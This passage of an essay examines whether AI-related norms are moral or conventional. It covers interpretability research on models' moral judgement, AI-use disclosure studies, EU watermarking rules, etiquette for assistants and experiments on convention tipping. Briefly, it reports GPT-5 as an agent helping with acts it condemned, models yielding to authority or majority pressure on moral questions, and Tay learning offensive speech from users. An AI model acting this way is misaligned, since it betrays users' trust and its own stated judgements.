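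In each model they had already found ten attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that strongly affected moral answers. They measured a head's effect by copying its output from one phrase of a pair into the processing of the other and recording how much the answer changed. Heads specific to morality should account for much less of the effect in the other normative pairs. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the heads' share of the effect was the same for both kinds of pair (a ratio of 1.00), and without the word the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter in both cases. So these models judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components, which is roughly what Sackris expects of people. However, only 22 of the pairs concerned etiquette, so the evidence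 is better for norms in general than for manners.

The same models can still name the standard that applies. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they rank the standard the annotators chose first 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of eight models tested, removing the part of the internal state associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent, and other verdicts less or not at all. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) adds some evidence that morality has a representation of its own. It trained a detector for each of six moral categories, such as care and loyalty, and found that the six overlap more than detectors for matched non-moral concepts do. The findings are compatible, because a model can represent a category and make little use of it when it reaches a verdict.

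Turiel asked four-year-olds to do more than label slavery "moral" and a hat "etiquette". They had to say what would happen if the rule changed. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* is closer to the experiments of Turiel's critics, because it uses taboo but harmless acts like Haidt's. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 condemned these acts slightly less than people do. The models' ratings of wrongness followed how much an act would bother someone and not how much harm it did. When the researchers asked GPT-5, working as an agent, to help with such acts, it often did, despite condemning them.

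*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether nine models change their answers when told that an expert or a majority favours a different one. On factual questions, GPT-4o followed 20.9 per cent of the prompts that pushed it towards the correct answer and 6.4 per cent of those that pushed it away. On moral questions the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 per cent, and the other models also distinguished little between the two kinds of prompt. This may not mean that the models treat moral questions as if authority settled them. They scored only about 50 per cent on the moral questions to begin with, near chance, so there may have been little for a prompt to overturn. An expert's opinion is also evidence, and an unsure person may reasonably give it weight without thinking that experts make things right. Turiel's question avoids this ambiguity because the teacher gives no opinion about hitting.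 She announces that there is no rule against it, and the child has to say whether that makes any difference.

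## Disclosure of AI use

Suppose a teacher announces that pupils may use AI systems for their essays and needn't say so. A pupil who then hands in an essay that an AI system wrote has broken no rule. But if the teacher asks whether she wrote it herself and she says yes, she is lying, and the announcement does nothing to excuse her. People who ask whether one should disclose AI use are usually asking several things at once:

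1. May one deceive people about AI involvement?
2. How much AI use calls for disclosure?
3. Which sign or wording discloses it?

Agreement can settle which sign to use, but it can't make deception acceptable. How much AI use calls for disclosure depends partly on what people accept and partly on what is right regardless of what they accept.

### Deceiving people about AI involvement

Whether to lie about AI use is not a conventional question under the five-question test. If every freelancer falsely swore that she had worked unaided, clients would stop believing any of them, and the lie would no longer benefit anyone. A liar profits only while most people tell the truth, so she doesn't want others to lie too, whereas a driver wants others to keep to the same side of the road. A client who paid for unaided work also has a legitimate complaint even if the whole trade thinks such lies are normal.

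Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, partly accept the view that if a scientific text is accurate and well written, it doesn't matter how the writer produced it. Chess players may not use computers because the game exists to test unaided thinking, while science exists to produce knowledge. But universities also use a person's papers to predict what she will be able to do next, and for that it matters who did the work. Even where it matters very little, lying about it is wrong. A shop may not sell machine-knitted socks as hand-knitted, even if the customer is foolish to insist on hand-knitted ones.

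Silence is harder to judge than a lie. The argument against it has the same form as the argument for keeping left:

1. Nobody may lead people into a false belief that matters to their choices, unless they have agreed to it or something weightier is at stake.
2. Readers here take an unmarked text to be a person's own work, and they care whether it is.
3. So someone who publishes an AI-written text here without a mark leads readers into a false belief of that kind.
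4. So, unless one of the exceptions applies, the publisher must tell them.

Only the second premise depends on what people do. Nobody feels deceived when a president reads a speech that somebody else wrote, because everyone knows about speechwriters. If everyone assumed that AI helped write every business email, not mentioning it would deceive no one.

Many freelancers think this has already happened. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 of them, then surveyed 100 more and 145 clients. The most common practice in the interviews was to mention AI only if the client asked. One worker said that raising the subject would be as odd as discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. Some 63.5 per cent of the workers believed that clients could spot AI use most of the time. Clients were less sure, rating their own ability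 at 3.11 out of 5. The workers are relying on common knowledge that doesn't exist, so their silence sometimes misleads clients unintentionally.

### How much AI use calls for disclosure

People don't need to disclose that a computer checked their spelling, but an applicant whose cover letter is supposed to show how she writes must disclose it if an AI system wrote the letter. Between these cases, it is unclear what a reader should assume. Hwang and colleagues asked workers and clients which uses of AI were minor and which were major. Both groups called proofreading and summarizing minor. Workers also considered drafting emails minor, but clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. All the clients called coming up with ideas a major use, while many workers called it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming or final touches.

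If everyone understood that a writer must mention AI drafting but not AI brainstorming, a client who received a report without a note would know that AI hadn't drafted it but might have been used for brainstorming. A somewhat stricter or looser rule would also let clients draw conclusions from a missing note. So several rules in the middle of the range would work, and people benefit from sharing one.

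Some disclosure rules are still better than others. For research, Castellacci and colleagues propose that the duty to disclose should grow with the chance that an AI error goes unnoticed, multiplied by the harm it does if it spreads. Language editing scores low on both, because the author can see a clumsy sentence and it does little damage. Statistical analysis scores high on both, because nobody sees the mistake without redoing the work and later papers build on the result. Summaries of earlier research fall in between. A reader can look up an invented reference, but will find it harder to notice an idea credited to the wrong person. This criterion is sensible but covers only errors, and an error-free cover letter written by AI can still mislead an employer about the applicant.

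Readers are more likely than writers to think disclosure of AI use is necessary. In Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, 727 adults living in the United States each considered one imaginary case in which someone had written a text with AI help and no rule forbade it. Taking the part of either the reader or the writer, they said whether disclosure was necessary. The writers' odds of saying yes were 79.7 per cent lower than the readers'. If 80 in 100 readers said yes, for example, about 45 in 100 writers would. Roles were assigned at random, so the gap comes from the role and not from differences between the people in each group.

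The cases also differed in how the writer had used AI. Each figure below, worked out from the coefficients that Fang and colleagues report, is the number by which a feature multiplies the odds that someone calls disclosure necessary:

| | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| **The writer could have done as well without AI** | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| **The writer put in a lot of effort** | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| **The writer steered the AI closely** | 0.29 | 1.36 |
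| **The text keeps the AI's words almost unchanged** | 2.56 | 2.27 |

Neither effort nor the purpose of the text (to judge the writer, to teach or to entertain) made a reliable difference. Surprisingly, the third row shows that readers thought disclosure less necessary when the writer had steered the AI, while writers thought it more necessary. The headline gap of 79.7 per cent is for cases in which all four features are absent. If the writer steered closely and the other three features are absent, writers' odds are only about 5 per cent below readers' on the same coefficients. Most of the disagreement is therefore about texts in which the AI took the lead, which are the texts readers most want to know about.

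Freelancers and clients also disagree. Of the clients, 25.9 per cent expected workers to mention AI use without being asked, but 8.6 per cent of workers said they would. Some of the disagreement is misunderstanding. When Hwang and colleagues showed another 100 workers the written AI policies of actual clients, about half thought they had to disclose AI use even under policies that allowed it for some tasks, though most clients with such policies thought disclosure unnecessary. Clients who banned AI expected workers who broke the ban to say so, but workers often reasoned that this would only prove their misconduct. Clearer policies can correct the misunderstanding, but they won't make workers who break a ban more willing to admit it.

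Readers and writers both gain from having some line within the range, so choosing one is an impure coordination problem. Most people are sometimes readers and sometimes writers, so a compromise should be easier for them than for Gaus's persons A and I.

### What disclosure costs the person who makes it

In all thirteen experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. The university's own account, Ober (2025), *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, says that more than 5,000 people took part. It reports that students trusted a professor 16 per cent less on learning that he graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20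 per cent less when they disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and fell further if somebody else exposed the AI use.

Tech Monitor reports that Liz Lohn, the *Financial Times*'s director of product and AI, told a London audience that AI disclaimers were undermining the paper's brand. She said that readers who pay a lot take a disclaimer as a sign of cheapness, and that a few had cancelled their subscriptions.

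The penalty may depend on how unusual AI use is. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the code's author was said to have used AI and whether the author was labelled senior or junior, while the code stayed the same. Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 on a standardized scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Senior authors were rated 0.18 higher than junior ones for identical code. Of the reviewers, 97.8 per cent wrote code with AI themselves. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where 41 per cent had taken up AI, found a penalty, but it came almost entirely from reviewers who did not use AI.

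This evidence comes from a single company, and Butler and colleagues did not check how many reviewers noticed the message about AI. Some did, since reviewers mentioned AI in 12 per cent of their comments on code with the message and in 3 per cent of their comments on other code. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that even frequent AI users trusted people less if they disclosed using AI. Working among colleagues who all use AI may matter more than using it oneself. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) is a survey with 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users. Respondents' willingness to disclose AI use depended more on the norms around them than on how proud they were of the work.

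### A model of how disclosure could spread

If the stigma shrinks as disclosure becomes ordinary, each writer's best choice depends on what other writers do. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *p* be the share of AI-using writers who disclose. A writer who discloses pays *s*(1 − *p*) in stigma, which is *s* when nobody else discloses and nothing when everybody does. A writer who keeps silent pays *tp* in suspicion, because readers start to wonder about unmarked texts only when marks are common. Disclosing is cheaper when

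*s*(1 − *p*) < *tp*, that is, when *p* > *s*/(*s* + *t*).

If *s* is 3 and *t* is 1, the tipping point is 75 per cent:

| Share who disclose | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of disclosing** | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Cost of silence** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

If 70 per cent of writers disclose, a writer does better to stay silent, so some stop disclosing. Each one who stops makes silence more advantageous for the others, until nobody discloses. The opposite happens at 80 per cent, where the remaining writers start to disclose too. Conscientious people who disclose regardless of the consequences may be too few to start the move towards everyone disclosing. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers, of whom five (12 per cent) preferred to be fully open from the start.

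Writers are at no disadvantage when everybody discloses or when nobody does. If only writers mattered, choosing between the two would be like choosing which side of the road to drive on. But readers learn what they want to know only if writers disclose, so universal silence can be stable and comfortable for every writer while readers have a reason to object to it.

The tipping point depends on *s* and *t*. If AI use becomes as normal everywhere as it is at Microsoft, *s* might fall to 0.3, and writers would benefit from disclosing once 23 per cent of them did. But suspicion may also be weaker than the model assumes. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long found that audiences did not suspect AI use in polished public health messages that carried no disclosure. If *t* is only 0.1 and *s* is still 3, the tipping point is 97 per cent.

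Long also found substantial damage to trust when the AI use came out later, so silence is a gamble. Let *d* be the chance of exposure and *c* its cost. Disclosing then pays when

*p* > (*s* − *dc*)/(*s* + *t*).

With *s* at 3 and *t* at 1 again, and *c* at 5, a one-in-five chance of exposure lowers the tipping point from 75 to 50 per cent. If the chance is above three in five, a writer does better to disclose even if no one else does.

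### The adverse selection argument

Castellacci and colleagues do not expect voluntary disclosure to succeed. They start from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars keep them, and the cars left for sale get worse. Economists call this adverse selection. For science the argument runs:

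1. Evaluators can't reliably tell AI-assisted work from unassisted work.
2. So a strong list of publications may reflect skill at research or skill at using AI, and it becomes a worse guide to what a person can do.
3. Disclosure would restore the information, but each researcher who discloses bears the cost alone, while the benefit goes to the whole system.
4. So few will disclose, however often journals ask them to.

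Castellacci and colleagues cite figures that fit this. Only 1.5 per cent of medical manuscripts mention help from a language model, and revealing such help lowers readers' rating of a manuscript by 0.32 points out of 5. Saying "I used no AI" doesn't help an honest researcher much, since anyone can say it. They conclude that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardized and verifiable.

The tipping model also predicts that almost nobody discloses at present, so the 1.5 per cent figure is consistent with both accounts. They differ over what would happen if nearly everyone disclosed. In the tipping model, a writer who stopped disclosing would then attract suspicion, so disclosure would survive without enforcement. On the adverse selection account, each writer would still gain by not disclosing, and disclosure would collapse once enforcement stopped. In that case universal disclosure could not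 be a convention in Lewis's sense, because each writer would prefer to be the exception, like the farmer who accepts help and gives none.

Castellacci and colleagues offer an example that suits the tipping model better. Medical researchers at first resisted registering clinical trials in advance because they saw it as an admission that nobody trusted them. Leading journals began to require registration and display it, and within about a decade it had become a sign of quality. Castellacci and colleagues hope that AI disclosure can follow the same path. They also say that no mandate will produce truthful disclosure while disclosure lowers a paper's rating, and they note that pre-registration remains a minority practice outside experimental psychology. Disclosure probably needs a push to get started. Whether it then lasts depends on whether the stigma fades, and the best evidence so far that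 it can comes from one company.

### The European rules

European law now requires disclosure in some areas. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, people must be able to know when they are talking to a chatbot. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it. Organizations must tell people when they publish deepfakes or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

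The definition of a deepfake stays close to the ban on deception, covering pictures, sound and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Lawmakers exempted text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. According to a practitioner's guide cited by PPC Land, checking the style is not enough, and a publisher who claims the exemption can no longer blame the AI for errors. Many readers would want a different rule. Fang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 6,000 people by the organization Trusting News, in which 93.8 per cent wanted journalists to disclose AI use. Both positions are reasonable. The exemption depends on whether someone answers for the text, while these readers also want to know how it was produced.

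The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission reports that about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they obey the law. According to the Commission, anyone who uses other means must show that these are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them case by case, so the code makes one solution stand out without forbidding the others.

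Under the code, most AI output must carry two hidden marks, a digitally signed record attached to the file and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry an attached record, so the code relies on the watermark alone and requires one in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A token is usually a word or part of one.

Length matters because text watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the system nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens fall in the favoured half. Suppose the nudge raises that share from 50 to 60 per cent. A watermarked text of 50 tokens typically has 30 in the favoured half, and an ordinary text reaches 30 by chance about one time in ten. At 200 tokens, the watermarked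 text typically has 120, which an ordinary text reaches about three times in a thousand. At 1,000 tokens, an ordinary text practically never reaches the typical watermarked count of 600.

The code exempts "very short text" without a length limit, and the law firm Freshfields takes the phrase to mean anything under 200 tokens. Watermarks become steadily more reliable as texts get longer, with no special change at 200. A limit of 150 or 300 would also have been reasonable, while a limit of 10 would have been pointless, so people can settle the number within a range, as they can with the age of majority. According to the code, watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts, and providers may restrict the matching detection tools to verified experts.

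The Commission's summary mentions an exception, which ended on 2 December 2026, for AI systems that were on the market before 2 August. The exception did not cover visible labels. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that, among the transparency duties, the amending law delayed only the duty to mark output in a machine-readable way, and PPC Land confirms that the labelling of deepfakes and public-interest text kept its August date. Content already in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

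In the model, the law raises the expected penalty for not disclosing AI use. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and hidden watermarks make detection more likely. The duty to label doesn't cover a freelancer's report to a client or a pupil's essay. But providers must watermark their output whoever uses it, so undisclosed AI use could become riskier there too, at least for people who paste in the text unchanged.

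### Rival signs

The choice of sign is the part of disclosure most like choosing which side of the road to drive on. The Commission tested several icons on people in several member states and found all of them easy to notice, so any would have worked, though an added word made some clearer. The code leaves colour, size and lettering open as long as the capital letters "AI" are the main element. A country whose language laws rule out the English letters may use its own letters.

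Sparkles, the sign that software makers use most, often mean that a feature runs on AI, according to Smashing Magazine. A sparkle beside a picture could therefore mean either that AI made the picture or that an AI feature is available. Sparkles could have served as the label for AI-made content if nobody had used them for anything else, but people would now have to unlearn one meaning to learn the other.

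Europe, China and the software industry have settled on different signs:

| | Europe | China | Software industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pictures and text** | "AI", with "generated" or "modified" encouraged | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", with "generated" or "synthesised" | Sparkles, or a maker's own "AI" label |
| **Sound** | A short spoken notice | Words, or the rhythm short long short short | No common sign |
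| **Is the sign compulsory?** | The letters are, for signatories; the official icon is optional | Yes | No |

The European code also allows a tone in place of the spoken notice in audio, but only if the publisher explains the tone through public information campaigns or repeated notices. This condition fits Lewis's point about common knowledge. Even listeners who know Morse code may need an explanation of the Chinese rhythm, because it spells "AI" only with a pause after the second beep. Without the pause, the same four beeps are the letter L. A task force under the code is meant to develop a common European sound.

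Some features of a label are less arbitrary than its shape. The code requires the label to be visible by the time someone first sees the content, and PPC Land's guide adds that a note at the foot of an article doesn't count. This rule follows from the ban on deception, because a reader who finds the label only after believing the article has already been misled. PPC Land also reports that the code may only encourage the words "generated" and "modified" because "generated" could suggest that a work has no human author and therefore no copyright. This gives publishers a financial reason to prefer "modified", but a publisher who writes it under a picture that an AI system made from scratch is deceiving people, even though the sign is approved.

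Writers and readers may also want different amounts of detail. Among Wei and colleagues' respondents, those who were cautiously willing to disclose generally preferred to explain how they had used AI, because they feared that a bare label would make people think they had done nothing. But PPC Land cites 2026 research in which long disclosures that named tools and described human oversight reduced trust more than brief labels did. The code encourages a short label that opens into a longer explanation, which might suit both groups.

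Machines also need a shared sign. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA currently meets the code's requirements for signed records, though the code does not name it. A camera maker, a newspaper and a browser developer all gain from using the same format, and none would gain from switching alone to a better one. Watermarks have no common format yet. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermarks work with one another's detectors, so for now software that recognizes one company's mark may miss another's.

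## Etiquette, and who sets it by default

A label tells people that AI was involved, and etiquette covers much of the rest, such as how an AI system should address its users and how people should use AI with one another. Often, part of an etiquette question has an answer that is right whatever people accept, and their acceptance settles the rest.

### How an AI system should treat people

An assistant that writes German must call its user *du*, as friends do, or *Sie*, as strangers do. Neither word is rude in itself. *Du* from a bank clerk offends people only because they expect *Sie*, and some companies call all their customers *du* without giving offence. Custom settles which word shows respect, but an assistant shouldn't treat people with contempt whichever word it uses.

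Directness is also partly a matter of convention. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to check a business plan that contains a ruinous mistake. In some offices a good adviser would start with the mistake, and in others with praise for the plan. Either is fine if the woman learns about the mistake. Calling the plan "interesting" is enough where everyone understands that to mean "wrong", but not where she would take it as a compliment.

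Custom can also settle whether an assistant reports finished work at once or saves its messages for the evening, but no custom makes it right to wait until evening to tell a user that they are about to take a double dose of medicine.

Much of the open part isn't conventional, because users don't need to agree on it. One user's assistant can use *du* and be blunt while her neighbour's uses *Sie* and is tactful, and neither user is worse off. Agreement matters once the assistant deals with other people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. A user may set up his assistant to use racist slurs in private, but when it talks to somebody else, the group's norms determine what is appropriate.

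### How people should use AI with one another

Some people bring an AI notetaker to video calls to record and summarize the conversation. The others on the call have a claim not to be recorded without their consent. Custom can settle how to ask for it, for example in the invitation, aloud at the start, or through a name in the participant list. It can even settle that staying on the call after an announcement counts as consent. But this works only for people who can leave, and a junior employee may not feel able to leave a meeting their manager is running.

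In the United States, federal law lets people secretly record conversations they take part in, while California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. This variation doesn't make consent a convention, since a law may permit something that wrongs people. Custom does affect what people expect, and a politician at a press conference can't complain about the microphones. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Leibo and colleagues recommend to designers of AI systems, explains privacy as information flowing appropriately for its setting. That accounts well for the press conference, but staff would still have a complaint if their workplace's norms allowed managers to record them in the toilets.

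Unedited AI text raises a different problem. Suppose a manager has an AI system expand a one-line question into a 1,000-word memo, which he sends to ten colleagues without reading it. At 250 words a minute, they spend a total of 40 minutes reading it, while he saves perhaps ten. If they all did this to one another, they would all be worse off. The manager is like the farmer who accepts help with the harvest and gives none. The rule against sending such memos therefore asks people to cooperate, and no alternative rule would be equally good.

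A team can agree on where raw AI text is welcome. Programmers may want a full AI-written error report in a log but resent it in a chat. They can also agree to put a short summary at the top of the report. Whether a sender must check the text depends partly on what readers assume, but someone has to check any claim that people will rely on.

### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, have a general theory of how people know what is fitting. They argue that people answer three questions, usually without noticing, and seldom calculate. The questions, taken from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, are "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" The theory models a person as something like a language model, which continues a pattern based on everything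 it has absorbed.

Three definitions do most of the work:

1. A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. This definition comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan.
2. A *sanction* is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip that never reaches the person it is about.
3. A *norm* exists where sanctions encourage some behaviour, and the sanctioning is itself a convention that holds among strangers across a society.

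Suppose a man who answers his telephone with "hello" had his memories rewritten so that people had always answered with "duck duck duck". If he would now say that too, "hello" was a convention for him. This test does not use Lewis's conditions about preferences and common knowledge. Under it, as for Southwood and Eriksson, something can be a convention without being a norm, or the reverse. Makers of nuts and bolts match each other's sizes by convention, although nobody need scold those who don't. People approve of skilful woodworking, but a joiner follows good technique because the joint holds, not because of precedent.

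Leibo and colleagues argue against a single standard of manners for AI because appropriate behaviour depends on the setting. The same language model could run a comedy-writing app and a technical support app, and a user who opens the comedy app has accepted jokes that would be out of place in the support app. A general chatbot usually doesn't know who is using it, why, or whether an audience is watching, so companies make it as bland as possible and it sounds like a corporate helpline.

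Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a newer statement of their theory, that it is simpler than theories like Lewis's. Those theories treat conventions as equilibria, so a modeller must first decide how much each outcome is worth to each person, and small changes in those numbers can change the result. That is a fair complaint about payoff models, but a network trained on a whole culture's writing is hardly a simple replacement. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture began.

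The theory describes what people treat as fitting, which is not always right. Leibo and colleagues note that people once considered slavery appropriate, and they cite research in which women volunteered for unrewarding but necessary tasks more often than men and were asked to do them more often. In their earlier paper, they hold that an act would stop being inappropriate if people stopped treating it that way. That is true of wearing a hat in church, but if everyone grew used to secret recording, the people recorded could still have a complaint.

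### Why pointless rules can be useful

Many customs have no direct benefit for anyone. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call these "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine trips, they carried 402 arrows and used only nine of them. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

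Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules show people whether their group still enforces its rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents who met in pairs, with one agent as the possible victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. Some agents always punished offences when they were bystanders and paid a small cost at each meeting to show it. The others never punished. Rule-breakers obeyed only in front of punishers. If the rule was important, the victim gained 1 when the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. With a share θ of punishers, and leaving out the cost of signalling, an important meeting was worth on average

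θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

to the victim, so belonging to the group paid only if more than half its members were punishers. Agents didn't know θ and had to estimate it from the bystanders they met. They could leave the group at any time.

Suppose a scare leaves an agent with very little evidence, equivalent to 1.2 meetings with punishers and 0.8 with non-punishers. It then estimates θ, the share of punishers, at 1.2/2, or 60 per cent. One meeting with a non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and staying looks like a mistake. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, the agent sees ten bystanders for each important meeting. If six of them are punishers, the estimate is 7.2/12, still 60 per cent, and the agent has risked a loss in only one of the ten meetings.

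The simulations support this when signalling lowers payoffs only slightly. Where 60 per cent of a group were punishers and nine meetings in ten concerned silly rules, about three quarters of groups survived a scare, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they became stable. When only 40 per cent were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when agents were already confident about θ, silly rules lowered payoffs without any benefit, and when signalling lowered payoffs more, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. Because this is a model, it shows how such rules could be useful, not that the Awá's rules are.

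Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an AI system that learns rules by watching people needs to know which rules matter, so that when it can't follow them all, it gives up the dress code before the speed limit. They also argue that if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules, people would see fewer signs of whether others uphold the important ones.

Writing assistants may cause the opposite problem by adding the right greeting and thanks to every email, which would make considerate and contemptuous senders look alike. In the model, a signal carries no information if non-punishers also send it.

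### How a group settles on a convention and drops it

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how arbitrary customs begin and end. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a person and a randomly chosen partner both typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. People saw only their own partners' choices and didn't know how large the group was, but every group soon settled on one name.

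The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. The results depended sharply on how many there were:

| Confederates as a share of the group | Other members who took up the new name |
|---|---|
| **Under 25%** | 6% on average |
| **25 to 27%** | 72 to 100% |
| **31%** | All |

In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people choose whichever name has been more common among their recent partners. Suppose a person remembers her last twelve partners and switches once seven have used the new name. If 15 per cent of her partners are confederates, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve were confederates is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches then uses the new name with others, which makes those people more likely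 to switch.

Centola and colleagues warn that the tipping point isn't always 25 per cent. In their model it is lower when people have shorter memories and slightly higher when they are biased towards the old convention. Nobody in the experiment had reason to be attached to the old name, whereas people have accepted persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that one can predict a tipping point from measurable features of a population.

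Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Groups usually had 24 copies of one model. Two copies at a time each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds, but the instructions didn't mention a larger group. Every group settled on a single letter, and three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

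The choice between Q and M was not entirely arbitrary. With no history, copies of Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, but by their third round they picked it 56.3 per cent of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to mismatches. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, a copy chose M 55 per cent of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, a copy that had played M and then Q would have chosen Q 55 per cent of the time, but it did so only 15 per cent of the time. A test of a single copy's first choice would have missed this preference, which appeared only when copies interacted.

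The preference also affected how easily a group switched letters. With one model, a single committed copy in a group of 48 could overturn the less favoured letter. With another, overturning the favoured letter took 16 of 24 copies, a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 dropped the less favoured letter without any pressure. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure* cautions that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations, so the exact thresholds may not carry over. Still, a company could tilt a custom through a model's defaults without anyone intending or noticing it.

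People often have only seconds to coordinate. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how a pedestrian and a driver settle who goes first when they reach a crossing together. Ninety-six adults played 3,456 rounds of a game, each about six seconds long. Each player began with 50 points, lost points by changing speed and gained 50 by crossing first. In a collision, the driver lost 100 points and the pedestrian lost 150.

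Yang and colleagues compared good rounds with bad ones and found three features of successful crossings: the outcome became clear early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and both recognized who was better placed to go first. They wrote these principles into instructions for a language model, then trained a smaller, faster program to copy its decisions. A person paired with this program scored nearly four times as much as a person paired with a program that came from a model without the principles, and 43 per cent more than two people playing together. Programs trained only to imitate human players did less well.

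The principle that the better-placed player goes first is much like the possession rule in Hawk-Dove, because it lets two players who both want priority take different roles. Without it, the program scored badly against a copy of itself. But the custom favors cars, which tended to go first even when neither side had a head start, and the pedestrian had more to lose in a crash. A machine that learns the custom also learns that the more vulnerable party gives way, although drivers owe pedestrians care whatever the custom is.

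### Whose acceptance counts

When an assistant has a billion users, the company behind it makes many of these choices for all of them. Leibo and colleagues describe an assistant's formality as a deliberate design choice. They compare the people paid to rate a model's answers to jurors rather than voters, because the company can tell them to apply its rubric and set their own preferences aside.

A default can also change how people treat each other. Suppose one assistant drafts 30 of every 100 emails in an office and opens them all with "I hope this finds you well". Like Centola's confederates, the assistant never switches to another greeting, and users who send its drafts unchanged add to the precedent. The comparison is imperfect because nobody pays office workers to match greetings, and they may discount a greeting they recognize as the software's. Still, a default can reach the share of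 encounters needed to change a custom without anyone intending the change.

A default needs the acceptance of the people it affects. Only the user needs to accept the tone an assistant takes with her, and a setting she can easily change does much to secure her acceptance. Notetaking software also affects people on the call who never chose it and can't change the host's settings. Under Gaus's principle, each of them must have reason to accept the practice, so even a billion users can't accept silent recording on behalf of a supplier who joins one call.

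Manners also depend on local acceptance. German speakers can settle when *Sie* is polite, whatever users elsewhere prefer. Leibo and colleagues expect a single worldwide standard to produce a "lowest common denominator" that pleases nobody. They propose that the maker of a base model supply the fundamental safety and legal safeguards, while communities and app developers adapt its manners and disclose the norms they have built in.

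Leibo and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with this plan. An extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and the chatbot's maker would have to decide whether to stop it. Members of a community may each leave the work of correcting a shared chatbot to the others. They may also find it hard to move to a community with better manners if their friends stay behind. A system that learns from its users can learn from the wrong ones, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 when a group of users deliberately taught it to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues suggest testing newly learned norms before putting them into effect.

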